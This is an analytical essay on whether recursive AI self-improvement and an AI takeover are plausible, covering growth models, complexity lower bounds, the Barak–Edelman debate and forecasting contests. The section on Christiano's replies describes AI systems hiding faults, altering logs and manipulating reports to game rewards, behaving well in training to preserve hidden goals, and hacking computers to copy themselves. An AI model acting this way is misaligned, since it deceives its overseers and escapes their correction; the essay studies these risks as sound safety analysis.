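P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow discussed it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Aaronson had put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 97% before the refutation of ETH and lowered it to 95% afterwards. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP then raised it to 96%.

These changes are small, and there is a good reason not to treat P ≠ NP as just another conjecture like ETH. In a draft from about two years before the refutations, Gasarch gave two reasons for believing P ≠ NP. Many people had failed to find a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and a fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. He found the second reason more convincing. He noted that the 3SUM and shortest-route conjectures and ETH had no comparable support, although he believed them too. All three have since failed. About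 15 to 20 problems were known to be equivalent to 3SUM, whereas Fortnow counts tens of thousands of equivalent NP-complete problems.

Experts disagree about when a proof might come. Aaronson thinks it could be close. Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime "by man or machine", because it would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible neural network, and theorists do not understand why neural networks work as well as they do. A reader replied that AI might soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months, and that people once had no idea how to rule out every possible arrangement in the sphere-packing problem. Past forecasts give both sides reason for caution. Gasarch predicted in 2006 that someone would prove the Unique Games Conjecture by 2011, and in January 2026 he still expected a proof to take another 10 to 20 years. In November,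 Fortnow wrote that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, though he still thought P versus NP needed techniques that AI would not find on its own.

A proof that P = NP, or that P ≠ NP, might change little for a machine trying to improve itself, because it would still be a worst-case, asymptotic result. In November, Fortnow asked his readers what they could do with P = NP, apart from breaking codes, that they could not already do by other means.

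## How much could repeated self-improvement yield?

The hardness conjectures concern the resources needed to solve particular problems, whereas premise 3 of the superintelligence argument concerns whether each improvement a system makes to itself is easier or harder to achieve than the last. Theoretical computer scientists have written little about the second question. Much of the detailed work comes from people outside the field, including Yudkowsky, Thorstad and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

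### A growth model with three outcomes

One equation captures much of the disagreement:

dI/dt = k·I^r

I is the system's intelligence, k sets the pace, and r measures how strongly intelligence feeds back into improvement. If r is 1, a system that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, so its intelligence grows by a constant percentage each year. If r is below 1, the system keeps improving but the percentage shrinks over time, while if r is above 1 the percentage keeps rising. The table starts from I = 1, with k = 0.1 a year.

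| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

For any r except 1, the solution is I^(1−r) = 1 + (1 − r)kt, where t is the number of years. With r = 1.5, this becomes 1/√I = 1 − 0.05t, so I becomes infinite at year 20. No real machine can be infinitely intelligent, so some limit the model omits must apply before then. Bostrom's model, which reaches infinity at 18 months, has the same problem.

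Changing k only changes how soon things happen, while changing r changes the kind of growth. But r is hard to estimate early on, because after five years the highest figure in the table is only 14% above the lowest, and nobody can measure intelligence that precisely.

In Bostrom's account, which Thorstad sets out in detail, the rate of improvement equals the design effort going into the system divided by the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires. If the first grows as I^a and the second as I^b, then r = a − b. Suppose b is 0.5, which means ideas are getting harder to find. If a is 1, r is 0.5 and growth slows. But if each doubling of intelligence also lets developers run twice as many copies of the system, a is 2 and r is 1.5. Two people can therefore agree about how quickly research gets harder and still disagree about whether to expect an explosion.

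Complexity theory supplies neither number, because AI research is not an exactly defined problem. The number of copies developers can run depends on chips, electricity and money. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, was reportedly interested in finding complexity results about self-improvement, but no such theorem has become part of the debate. Thorstad quotes a report that Horvitz and Bart Selman wrote for a panel of AI researchers, in which they instead regretted a tendency to dwell on "radical long-term outcomes of AI research".

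### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the yield from repeated self-improvement the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more. The reaction doubled every two minutes, which was slow enough to control, because a few of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to produce the same growth factor on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate in advance when the reaction would sustain itself. Yudkowsky thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to make a similar calculation for AI.

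One of the three possibilities Yudkowsky described is an "intelligence fizzle", in which linear gains in performance take exponentially more computing, so returns are logarithmic. Suppose an AI invests a million units of work and gets back log₁₀(1,000,000) = 6. Adding those 6 units to its investment raises the return only to about 6.000003, and further reinvestment adds almost nothing. In this scenario, millions of copies of John von Neumann would accomplish only logarithmically more than one.

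In an "intelligence combustion", AI speeds up economic growth without a sudden jump, because no single system matters much compared with an economy of seven billion people. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.

Yudkowsky defended the third possibility, the explosion. His evidence was that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also argued that people have never been able to use their discoveries to make their brains bigger or faster, whereas an AI could buy more hardware or rewrite its own algorithms.

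The second point is a good reason not to assume that AI will grow at the same rate as the human economy. The first is weaker, and Yudkowsky called his short version of it "incredibly oversimplified". Evolution is a blind search, and our ancestors' growing intelligence did little to direct it, so its pace is weak evidence of how hard each step would be for an engineer.

The fizzle argument comes closest to complexity theory, but it has the same weakness as the NP-hardness objection, since it treats AI research as an exhaustive search. Yudkowsky thought the question was closer to economics than to physics or computer science, because a rational agent, unlike a pile of uranium, tries to get around obstacles. He wanted each side to write its assumed returns as a formula and say which historical observations would refute it.

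### When an algorithm cannot get faster

Theorists can contribute more on the narrower question of how much faster software can get at a fixed task. One such task is matrix multiplication, which makes up much of the work of training a neural network. Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that the running time for multiplying two n × n matrices cannot have an exponent below 2, because an algorithm has to write down all n² entries of the answer. The table shows how the best proven exponent has fallen from the school method's 3, and how many steps each exponent implies when n is 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

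| Date | Exponent | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 1,000 billion |
| 1969 | 2.81 | 170 billion |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 3.18 billion |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | 3.05 billion |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |

Returns on efforts to lower the matrix multiplication exponent diminished severely from 1990 to August 2026. Over more than three decades, the improvements changed only the third decimal place, according to Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) made the last of these improvements in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. They restated the underlying optimisation problem so that they could solve larger versions of it, then designed a new algorithm for it and refined it with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models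 to improve programs. This lowered the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177, which saves about 0.15% of the steps when multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices.

Two months later OpenAI lowered the bound by another 0.12. All the work since 1990 had refined one approach, the laser method, and theorists had proved that a broad version of it could not get below 2.3078. That limit did not apply to OpenAI's proof, which used a new technique.

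The laser method starts from an efficient calculation that contains many small matrix products. Researchers could not combine these into one large product, because the same index numbered rows in some of the products and columns in others. They had to discard products until the rest no longer overlapped. The new technique combines them with extra work that becomes negligible when the calculation is large enough. Volker Strassen had obtained an exponent of 2.479 from an example from the 1980s. Li showed that applying the new technique once to the same example gives 2.322, which is lower than any exponent from the laser method.

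*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) then showed that no combination of the new proof's ingredients could bring the exponent below 9/4. This was again a limit on one approach, but on 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no approach can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) places that proof among the company's other recent results. Even a superintelligence could now improve only constant factors and other terms that don't affect the exponent. Those terms matter a great deal in practice, though. AI developers mostly use versions of the school method, because it suits their chips and the methods with the lowest exponents have enormous constants.

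The minimum spanning tree problem had even less room left for improvement. It asks which set of links connects every point of a network with the lowest total weight. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. The algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of links, and no algorithm can do fundamentally better, because any algorithm has to look at every link. They wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had generated all the main ideas, as Aaronson reported, and that they had checked and simplified its work. Aaronson called the question a "huge open problem for decades", and his wife, a complexity theorist, had spent about two years on it.

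But the best earlier method of this kind was only slightly slower than linear. Its running time had an extra factor, the inverse Ackermann function, which grows so slowly that it is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist, according to Cristian in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?* A linear-time method that makes random choices had been known since the 1990s. The new algorithm is a major theoretical result, but it has very little practical benefit for a self-improving machine.

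There was more room to improve the constant factors. The first explicit bound for the new kind of algorithm was 944m comparisons between the costs of links. Bosagh Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, reduced this to 5.824m and proved that some networks require more than 1.641m. The guarantee improved by a factor of about 160 within days, and can now improve by at most another factor of 3.55. These figures count only comparisons, so a program's running time could still fall by more.

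Lower bounds therefore limit what better software can achieve, but only for a fixed task. Much of the progress in AI has come from changing the task. In the late 2010s, developers replaced older language models with transformers, which compute something different and learn better. Nobody has proved a useful lower bound on the computation needed to produce a system that can do AI research.

### Can a program learn anything by rewriting itself?

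Another argument for diminishing returns uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of text or code. Suppose a program P₁ writes P₂, which writes P₃, and so on, with no outside input. Someone can then describe Pₙ by giving P₁, the number n, and an instruction to run the chain that far. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so the complexity of Pₙ exceeds that of P₁ by at most about log₂ n bits plus a constant. After a million generations, the log₂ n term is about 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text.

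*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) attributed this result to Matt Mahoney, a data compression specialist. Yampolskiy took it to imply that self-improving programs could gain very little knowledge in practice.

The bound is correct, but it ignores computing time. A short program can play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, but it would take far too long to choose its first move. A program that plays well within a second is far more useful, even if its Kolmogorov complexity is no higher. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and random moves, and became stronger than the best existing chess program by playing against itself. If its random choices came from a short seed, anyone with the seed, the code and enough computing power could recreate the final network. The network's Kolmogorov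 complexity had therefore hardly grown during training, even though it now stored the results of an enormous amount of computation.

Learning theorists have made a similar point about language models. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues accepted that a model cannot create information by training on its own answers. But models are often better at judging answers than at producing them. A model can therefore generate many answers and train on those it rates highest, so that it later gives a good answer at the first attempt. Huang and colleagues called this "sharpening". The simplest method they analysed works well only if the original model already gives good answers reasonably often. A model that gives a good answer once in a million attempts needs about a million attempts to find one to train on.

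Mahoney's bound also assumes a closed system, whereas an AI that runs experiments or receives corrections from its users keeps taking in new information. Yampolskiy treated it as an open question whether self-improvement could happen in isolation. The answer matters for safety because an AI that needs outside data would be easier to slow down.

Yampolskiy collected many other possible obstacles. A program that optimises other programs might make itself 20% faster on its first pass over its own code, another 3% faster on the second, and no faster after that. This shows that self-improvement can stop quickly, but such a program only does the same job faster and never gets better at finding improvements. Yampolskiy also thought that small errors might build up across generations, and that a system would struggle to test for intelligence above its own. Developers can reduce these practical difficulties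 by testing each version on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

He also offered a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. If a program that cannot solve a problem could rewrite itself into one that can, the rewriting would count as part of its solution, so the original program could have solved the problem all along. The proof works only if anything a system could become able to do counts as something it can already do. The same reasoning would show that students never learn anything, because they could already do before a course whatever they can do after it.

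### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad relied more on economic history than on theorems. He compared research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 each unit of research effort achieved only an eighteenth as much as in 1971. He thought AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder for any researcher to make.

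This is good evidence that b is greater than zero. It does not establish the value of r, because the industry kept chips improving by putting far more people and money into research. AI systems that did research could add to that effort themselves.

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks answers this reply better. If developers make nine-tenths of a process infinitely fast but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Building a chip factory or a power station takes time even when the design is perfect. He also pointed to the limits of physics, since the best transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom.

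Thorstad then argued that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential growth in computing has produced only linear gains in chess ratings, Go ratings and weather forecasting. For chess, the result depends on the scale. A player with a 400-point rating lead can expect to score about ten times as much as the opponent, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of winning. Nobody knows which scale is right for research ability. Thorstad replied that anyone who expects explosive growth should name a measure that shows it.

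The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that an increase in intelligence leads to at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As his main example, he said that Turing was only somewhat more capable than an average person but helped to create the computer. Thorstad replied that this was a single case from the beginning of the field, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He added that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him without being able to design a computer.

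Rapid growth can also stop without warning. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 fitted the growth up to then with a curve that became infinite in 2026, but the actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

Thorstad makes a strong case against assuming that r will stay above 1 while intelligence grows a thousandfold. But that hypothesis is very ambitious, and he conceded that diminishing returns might not do much to stop research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. A machine ten times as good as the best human researchers would fall well short of the explosion he rejected but could still be dangerous.

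### What AI has done for AI development

AlphaEvolve provides some of the clearest figures on AI improving AI. Its language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions go into the next round. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important matrix multiplication routine 23% faster by dividing up the work differently. This cut the training time of Google's Gemini models, which AlphaEvolve itself uses, by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

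These figures fit Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. If a 23% speed-up saved only 1% of the training time, the routine must have taken about 5% of that time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. But one round of gains is not enough to estimate r, which depends on whether a better Gemini then finds larger or smaller improvements.

The spanning tree and matrix results support premise 2, because they show that by late 2026 AI systems were producing new ideas as well as tuning existing code. It is less clear that such results speed up the next round of AI research, and people may not keep up with them. While proving that 9/4 was optimal, OpenAI's model also proved the first lower bound of its kind for checking whether all the items in a list are different, which theorists had been unable to do since the early 1970s. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly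 Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that OpenAI did not point this out, and that two outside theorists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, discovered it when they read the paper. Zamir concluded that people still have to decide which results matter, at least for now. As long as they do, the time they need to read and choose is one of the bottlenecks.

Developers' own impressions are an unreliable measure of how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial published by the research organisation METR in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI tools, yet afterwards they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Models have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about AI research in late 2026. But the programmers' mistake is a reason for caution about estimates of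 r that rely on how much faster researchers feel they are working.

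## Would greater intelligence bring control over an unpredictable world?

Premise 5 of the superintelligence argument is that a more intelligent system will prevail when its goals conflict with ours. In 2022 two theorists at Harvard, the professor Boaz Barak and the doctoral student Ben Edelman, published the fullest reply to it, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They accepted that within a few decades AI would surpass people at software engineering, hacking and at least some of science. But they denied that this would let AI take control "by playing '3-dimensional chess'", meaning long-range plans too elaborate for people to follow. They told readers of LessWrong that the essay was closer to Barak's views than to Edelman's, and they presented its claims as more likely true than false.

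### Short-term and long-term goals

Barak and Edelman call a goal long-term if it requires planning on the scale needed to take over the world, in time, complexity and the number of people or machines involved. Maximising a company's value over the next decade is an example. Winning a chess game, designing a cheap bridge that can carry a given load and choosing shares to hold for a week are short-term goals, because someone can soon judge the result on its own merits.

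They argue that people would lose control only if two hypotheses were both true. The first is that someone will build a powerful AI with long-term goals, which they accept for the sake of argument. The second is that in several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. They think the second is necessary because a hostile AI would face people who by then have AI programmers, analysts and security tools with no aims beyond the task at hand.

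Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. An adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this should raise the firm's market share. The other firm has an AI chief executive whose strategy has no short explanation and pays off only if the board follows it blindly to the end. Barak and Edelman doubt that boards would agree to this, and they see little evidence that such strategies work outside games.

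The distinction is less sharp than they suggest. A reader of Barak's blog pointed out that scientists also pursue goals for years without knowing whether they will succeed. Richard Hamilton outlined an approach to proving the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. If AI systems become good at research programmes of this kind, they will already be doing some long-range planning.

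### How far ahead anyone can see

The first of the essay's six numbered claims is that skill at processing information helps less as the time horizon gets longer. For example, a weather model is much better than a simple rule at predicting tomorrow's rain, but for a particular day six months away, the historical average for that date is about as good as any forecast.

In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially. If the initial error is e₀, then after t days it is about e₀ × e^(λt), where λ is the rate of growth. A forecast stays useful until its error reaches a tolerable limit E, which happens after T = (1/λ) × ln(E/e₀) days. Making the measurements K times more precise therefore adds only (ln K)/λ days. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35, so measurements 1,000 times more precise add about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds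 another 20. Forecasting a year further ahead would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more precise.

This is a real limit on prediction in systems like the weather, and intelligence alone does not remove it. Barak and Edelman say in a footnote that they mean only that realistic systems are sensitive to small differences in starting conditions, not that they are chaotic in the full technical sense. Nobody has measured λ for politics or business, so the formula illustrates their argument but does not show where the limit lies.

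Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought chaos theory had been misapplied to this question. Chaos erases information about a system's starting point when the system stays within fixed bounds and settles into a stable long-run pattern. Kosoy argued that wealth and technology have instead kept growing for a very long time and are still far from any physical limit, so a planner can aim at these slow trends and work backwards to decide what to do now.

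Barak answered that the predictable part of the future is best described by fairly simple rules, while the rest is noise. He cited theorems from the analysis of Boolean functions, which studies rules that turn many yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. Suppose a rule depends on 101 independent facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and a forecaster gets each fact wrong 1% of the time. If the output is yes when most of the facts are true, the forecaster is still right about 94% of the time. If the output is yes when an odd number are true, one mistake flips the answer, and the forecaster is right only about 56% of the time. A plan that works only if a hundred guesses are all correct is similarly fragile.

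The theorems support Barak's suspicion of intricate plans, but they do not show that the best available plans are intricate. A capable planner could choose a plan that survives many mistakes. It could also correct its course as it went, which makes control easier than prediction. If errors double every two days and a pilot corrects them once a day, an error grows by only about 41% before the next correction. An AI seeking power would not need a ten-year forecast if it could notice and fix its mistakes faster than its opponents could respond. Barak and Edelman's best answer is that people with AI tools could respond quickly too.

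### What the test scores of Swedish executives show

As evidence for claim 1, Barak and Edelman used Swedish men's cognitive test scores from army entrance examinations. They expected jobs with long time horizons to demand less of the ability these tests measure than medicine or economics do.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675,000 |
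| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640,000 |

In the Swedish data, executives of large firms earned three times as much as doctors but had lower scores. Barak and Edelman added that if information processing were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above average. The data could not have shown this, because the scale runs from 1 to 9 with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2. Even a group with perfect scores would be only two standard deviations above average.

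The table also contains evidence against them, because scores rise with firm size. And when a job requires luck, charisma and experience as well as intelligence, selecting for all four lowers the average intelligence of the people who get it, even if more intelligence would always help. Edelman later agreed that this might be the weakest point in the essay.

### Chess with and without people

In chess, a more intelligent player can apparently win through plans its opponent cannot understand. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero might sacrifice a queen for an advantage many moves later, and the only full explanation could be an enormous tree of possible replies. But Barak and Edelman note that, unlike the real world, chess has few legal moves and no unpredictable events. Human champions also play without software, whereas people in a real conflict would use every tool they had.

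Chess teams that paired a person with a program supported the essay's argument only for a time. In the 1990s and 2000s, they consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman acknowledge in another footnote that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the person would add nothing. These tournaments are the nearest real contest to the one between their two firms. They can reply that business is much noisier than chess, but then their case for human leadership depends almost entirely on claim 1.

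### Training on short tasks

Claim 2 is that engineers may be able to extract powerful short-term modules from a system with long-term goals. Barak and Edelman cite early work on finding useful components inside neural networks. They also argue that, because checking an answer is easier than finding it, a system might be able to explain a hard-to-find plan to a simpler checker. They compare this to undergraduates learning quantum mechanics, which took humanity thousands of years to discover. Edelman later said that extracting the modules was more likely than not to be extremely hard.

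Claim 3 is that computing power and data may limit how far a system can improve by rewriting its own code, a form of the diminishing returns that Thorstad described.

Claim 4 concerns reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for good results. Suppose the reward comes only after H steps and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. The system reaches the reward with probability 0.99ᴴ, which is about 37% for 100 steps but about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. With so few successes, the system has little to learn from. AlphaZero partly avoided this problem because it could return to an earlier position and try another move, but a real company can't be returned to an earlier state.

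Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* later suggested a way around this obstacle. A model that has to predict an event a year away would first predict its own forecast at the next step, say a month later. Developers would reward it for matching that later forecast, and would use the real outcome only at the last step. This would turn one 12-month task into 12 one-month tasks. If this works, developers could use quick rewards to train long-range forecasting, and short-term and long-term AI would be harder to distinguish.

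Barak and Edelman expected developers to rely on quick rewards anyway. Their Claim 5 is that some powerful systems will have short-term training objectives, as language models do when they learn to predict the next word. Such a system might still learn long-term planning on the job, but they argue that its training will far outweigh its later experience. A worker who reads ten pages a day takes in about 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, while a future model might train on a trillion. The worker would need about 500,000 years to read that much, although the essay gives the figure as 5 million.

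Claim 6 is that short-term training will reliably produce a long-term goal only if that goal helps with the training task. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, learned to predict one word at a time. A system that maximised its total score over a long text might write "blah" over and over, because the first few would be bad predictions but after about ten, another "blah" would be very easy to predict. GPT-3 did not do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately, on text that people had written. Barak and Edelman expected most systems to resemble GPT-3 in this respect.

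### Takeover without better planning

The most important reply came from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher trained in theoretical computer science. He agreed that AI's advantage would probably be greatest on short, well-defined tasks, and sympathised with the essay's doubts about an AI outwitting humanity at three-dimensional chess. But he thought an AI could develop dangerous long-term goals even if nobody wanted it for long-range planning and it was no better at such planning than people.

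Christiano's first route starts with a company that trains an AI to write software. The company gets better results by running the code and measuring what happens than by reading it, so it rewards good measurements. This also rewards code that hides faults, alters logs or manipulates users' reports. Weeks later, the company discovers the tampering and trains the AI not to do it. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that people will eventually detect. In the second case, it cares about what people will discover long after its task is over. If 5% of systems had long-term goals of this kind and the other 95% kept getting caught, training would favour the 5%. Christiano made a "wild" guess of 40% that tampering would become a significant problem under existing training methods.

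The second route is deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training for the sake of some other goal. A system that already has a long-term goal, and understands that training changes systems that perform badly, has a reason to perform well so that it keeps its goal until people rely on it. Many different long-term goals would produce this good behaviour, and people could not distinguish such a system from an honest one by testing its behaviour alone. Christiano called the idea speculative but plausible, and put the chance that it would become a serious problem, soon enough to matter and resistant to simple fixes, at about 25%.

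Both routes weaken claim 6. Barak and Edelman assumed that a long-term goal would need some connection to the training objective. Christiano showed how almost any long-term goal could have one, because performing well in training protects the goal.

Another commenter argued that an AI with no advantage at long-range planning can still use short plans that exploit its better engineering, such as hacking into many computers and copying itself onto them. Barak and Edelman had listed hacking among the skills at which AI would excel, but they thought AI would also help defenders, perhaps by making it practical to prove far more software secure. Christiano considered cybersecurity an unusual case where defenders might win even against much more capable attackers, but he expected other targets to be harder to protect. He also warned that if alignment problems were widespread, the AIs people used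 for defence might join the attackers.

Edelman doubted that tampering could stay hidden for long. He compared a misaligned AI to a very badly behaved employee or shoddy accounts, which hurt the company itself and give it a reason to act. Another commenter replied that companies would remove the visible symptoms without fixing the underlying problem, much as people overuse antibiotics. Edelman also argued that the second hypothesis requires deception "all the time", because otherwise people could rely on whichever powerful systems were honest. Christiano agreed that occasional deception would be much less dangerous, but said people might be unable to tell which systems were honest.

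Barak proposed dividing work among separately trained AIs. One would suggest a feature, another would write the code and a third would test it. Each would have a goal people could understand, such as making a website respond faster. Christiano liked the idea but compared it to laypeople supervising a team of senior engineers who care only about looking good today. He was fairly optimistic that such arrangements could work, though far from certain.

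These exchanges moved the disagreement from premise 5 to premise 4. Barak and Edelman's alliance of people and short-term AIs could compete only if its AIs were trustworthy, and claim 1 gives no reason to think they would be. By the end, the two sides were fairly close. Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover at 10–20%, and Edelman agreed that the essay should lower people's estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe without ruling it out.

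### Forecasting contests in 2026

If people are already close to the limit of prediction, much better AI should not forecast much better than the best people. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has tested this since 2024 by comparing teams of ten professional forecasters with teams of ten bots, programs that typically gather news and use language models to estimate probabilities. In the table, zero means the teams did equally well and a negative score means the professionals did better. The figures are from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

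| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap of 0.26 points was far too small to show which team was better. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time. Individual professionals did slightly better than the team scores suggest, and four of them beat every bot.

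Bots did even better in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that a bot was leading the summer Cup on 20 August 2026, with people in second and third place. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reported that AI systems took the top two places in September and that no AI had won the contest before. Luck partly determines who comes top of a large leaderboard, so the team comparison is better evidence of typical ability.

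A third test gave a similar result. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

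AI systems had therefore caught up with very good human forecasters, but this is weak evidence of a ceiling. The scores would be equal if both groups were close to the limit of what anyone can predict, but also if the bots were improving quickly and about to overtake the humans. The bots gained almost 19 points between spring 2025 and spring 2026, so the second explanation is quite possible. If much stronger models still scored around zero after several more seasons, that would support Barak and Edelman. If the bots moved well ahead, that would show that the best people had not been close to the limit.

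Scores of this kind also cannot show how much of the future remains predictable. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record means little if the questions are about whether the sun will rise, so forecasters can only be ranked against one another. They can also be compared with market prices, because for some questions ForecastBench shows them the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. The prices may already have been close to the best possible forecasts, or the systems may not yet have learned to improve on them.

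All the scored questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament were also about events between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, whereas Claim 1 is mainly about plans that take years. The results are therefore little evidence of whether AI could choose a better ten-year strategy than a person. They do show that people can already get excellent short-range forecasts from AI advisers, as Barak and Edelman had thought plausible.

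A strategist also has to know how the future would change if someone acted differently. Alexander (2026) reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse at these than the best superforecasters. Causal questions are harder still, because a bad economy might cause both the victory and the crash. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying them with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

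## What did the theorists who accepted part of the argument believe?

Aaronson and Barak both expected AI to transform civilisation and thought it might endanger humanity, but neither accepted Yudkowsky's forecast of near-certain extinction. In November 2022, within days of Barak and Edelman's essay, Aaronson named this middle position in *Reform AI Alignment*. He was then almost halfway through a year working on AI safety at OpenAI.

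Some critics had called AI alignment a religion, with prophets and an end-times prophecy. Aaronson saw some truth in this, but pointed out that technology advances whether or not anyone believes in it. He joked that the religion was now large enough to have both an Orthodox branch, led by Yudkowsky and MIRI, and a Reform branch, named after the liberal branch of Judaism. He thought a large fraction of safety researchers in universities and companies belonged to the Reform branch.

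### Eight disagreements with Yudkowsky's school

Aaronson listed eight differences between the branches. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario, answered all eight in the comments. He accepted four as "basically right", though lopsided, and argued that the Orthodox side was correct about them: the importance of a few engineers, public outreach, misuse, and research on existing systems. He thought the other four mischaracterised the Orthodox view.

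One of the four he disputed was about the speed of takeoff. Aaronson wrote that the Orthodox worry most about an AI that goes from seeming harmless to plotting humanity's death within hours or days. He feared a "slow-moving trainwreck", in which informed people see the danger decades ahead but can't get everyone to act, as with climate change. Kokotajlo replied that even Yudkowsky had often mentioned much longer takeoffs, such as six months, and that his own estimate ran from a few months to a few years. Aaronson proposed calling a takeoff "foom" if it took a year or less, but not if it took a decade or more, and placed himself firmly in the slower camp. Kokotajlo's estimate was still far shorter than a decade, so the two did disagree, though Aaronson had overstated by how much.

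The Orthodox worried almost entirely about an AI that deceives people in pursuit of its own goal. Aaronson worried at least as much about people using AI as a weapon, which he expected to threaten humanity's existence much earlier. Kokotajlo guessed that AI capable of helping people destroy the world would come only about a year before AI that could do it alone, and he put the chance of destruction during that year at about 5%. Aaronson guessed that the gap would be decades. If he was right and humanity survived the misuse, people would have a long time to study alignment.

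Aaronson also thought AI could not be separated from other dangers. An invasion of Taiwan, for example, might change which country gets the most advanced chips. Kokotajlo agreed that other risks were large in absolute terms but thought the risk from unaligned AI was much larger. He therefore believed a good future depended on about a thousand engineers at AI companies doing a good job on safety.

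The Orthodox saw little value in safety research on systems such as GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2. Kokotajlo asked how studying DALL-E's failures could show which methods would work on a far more capable AI that might be deceiving its developers. Aaronson answered that researchers had already learned a lot from existing systems. A little reinforcement learning suppressed a surprising amount of misbehaviour, and researchers could look inside a language model trained to lie and find something like its "true beliefs". These results are useful, but they don't answer Kokotajlo's question, because nobody had tried the methods on a model that could hide its beliefs from the researchers.

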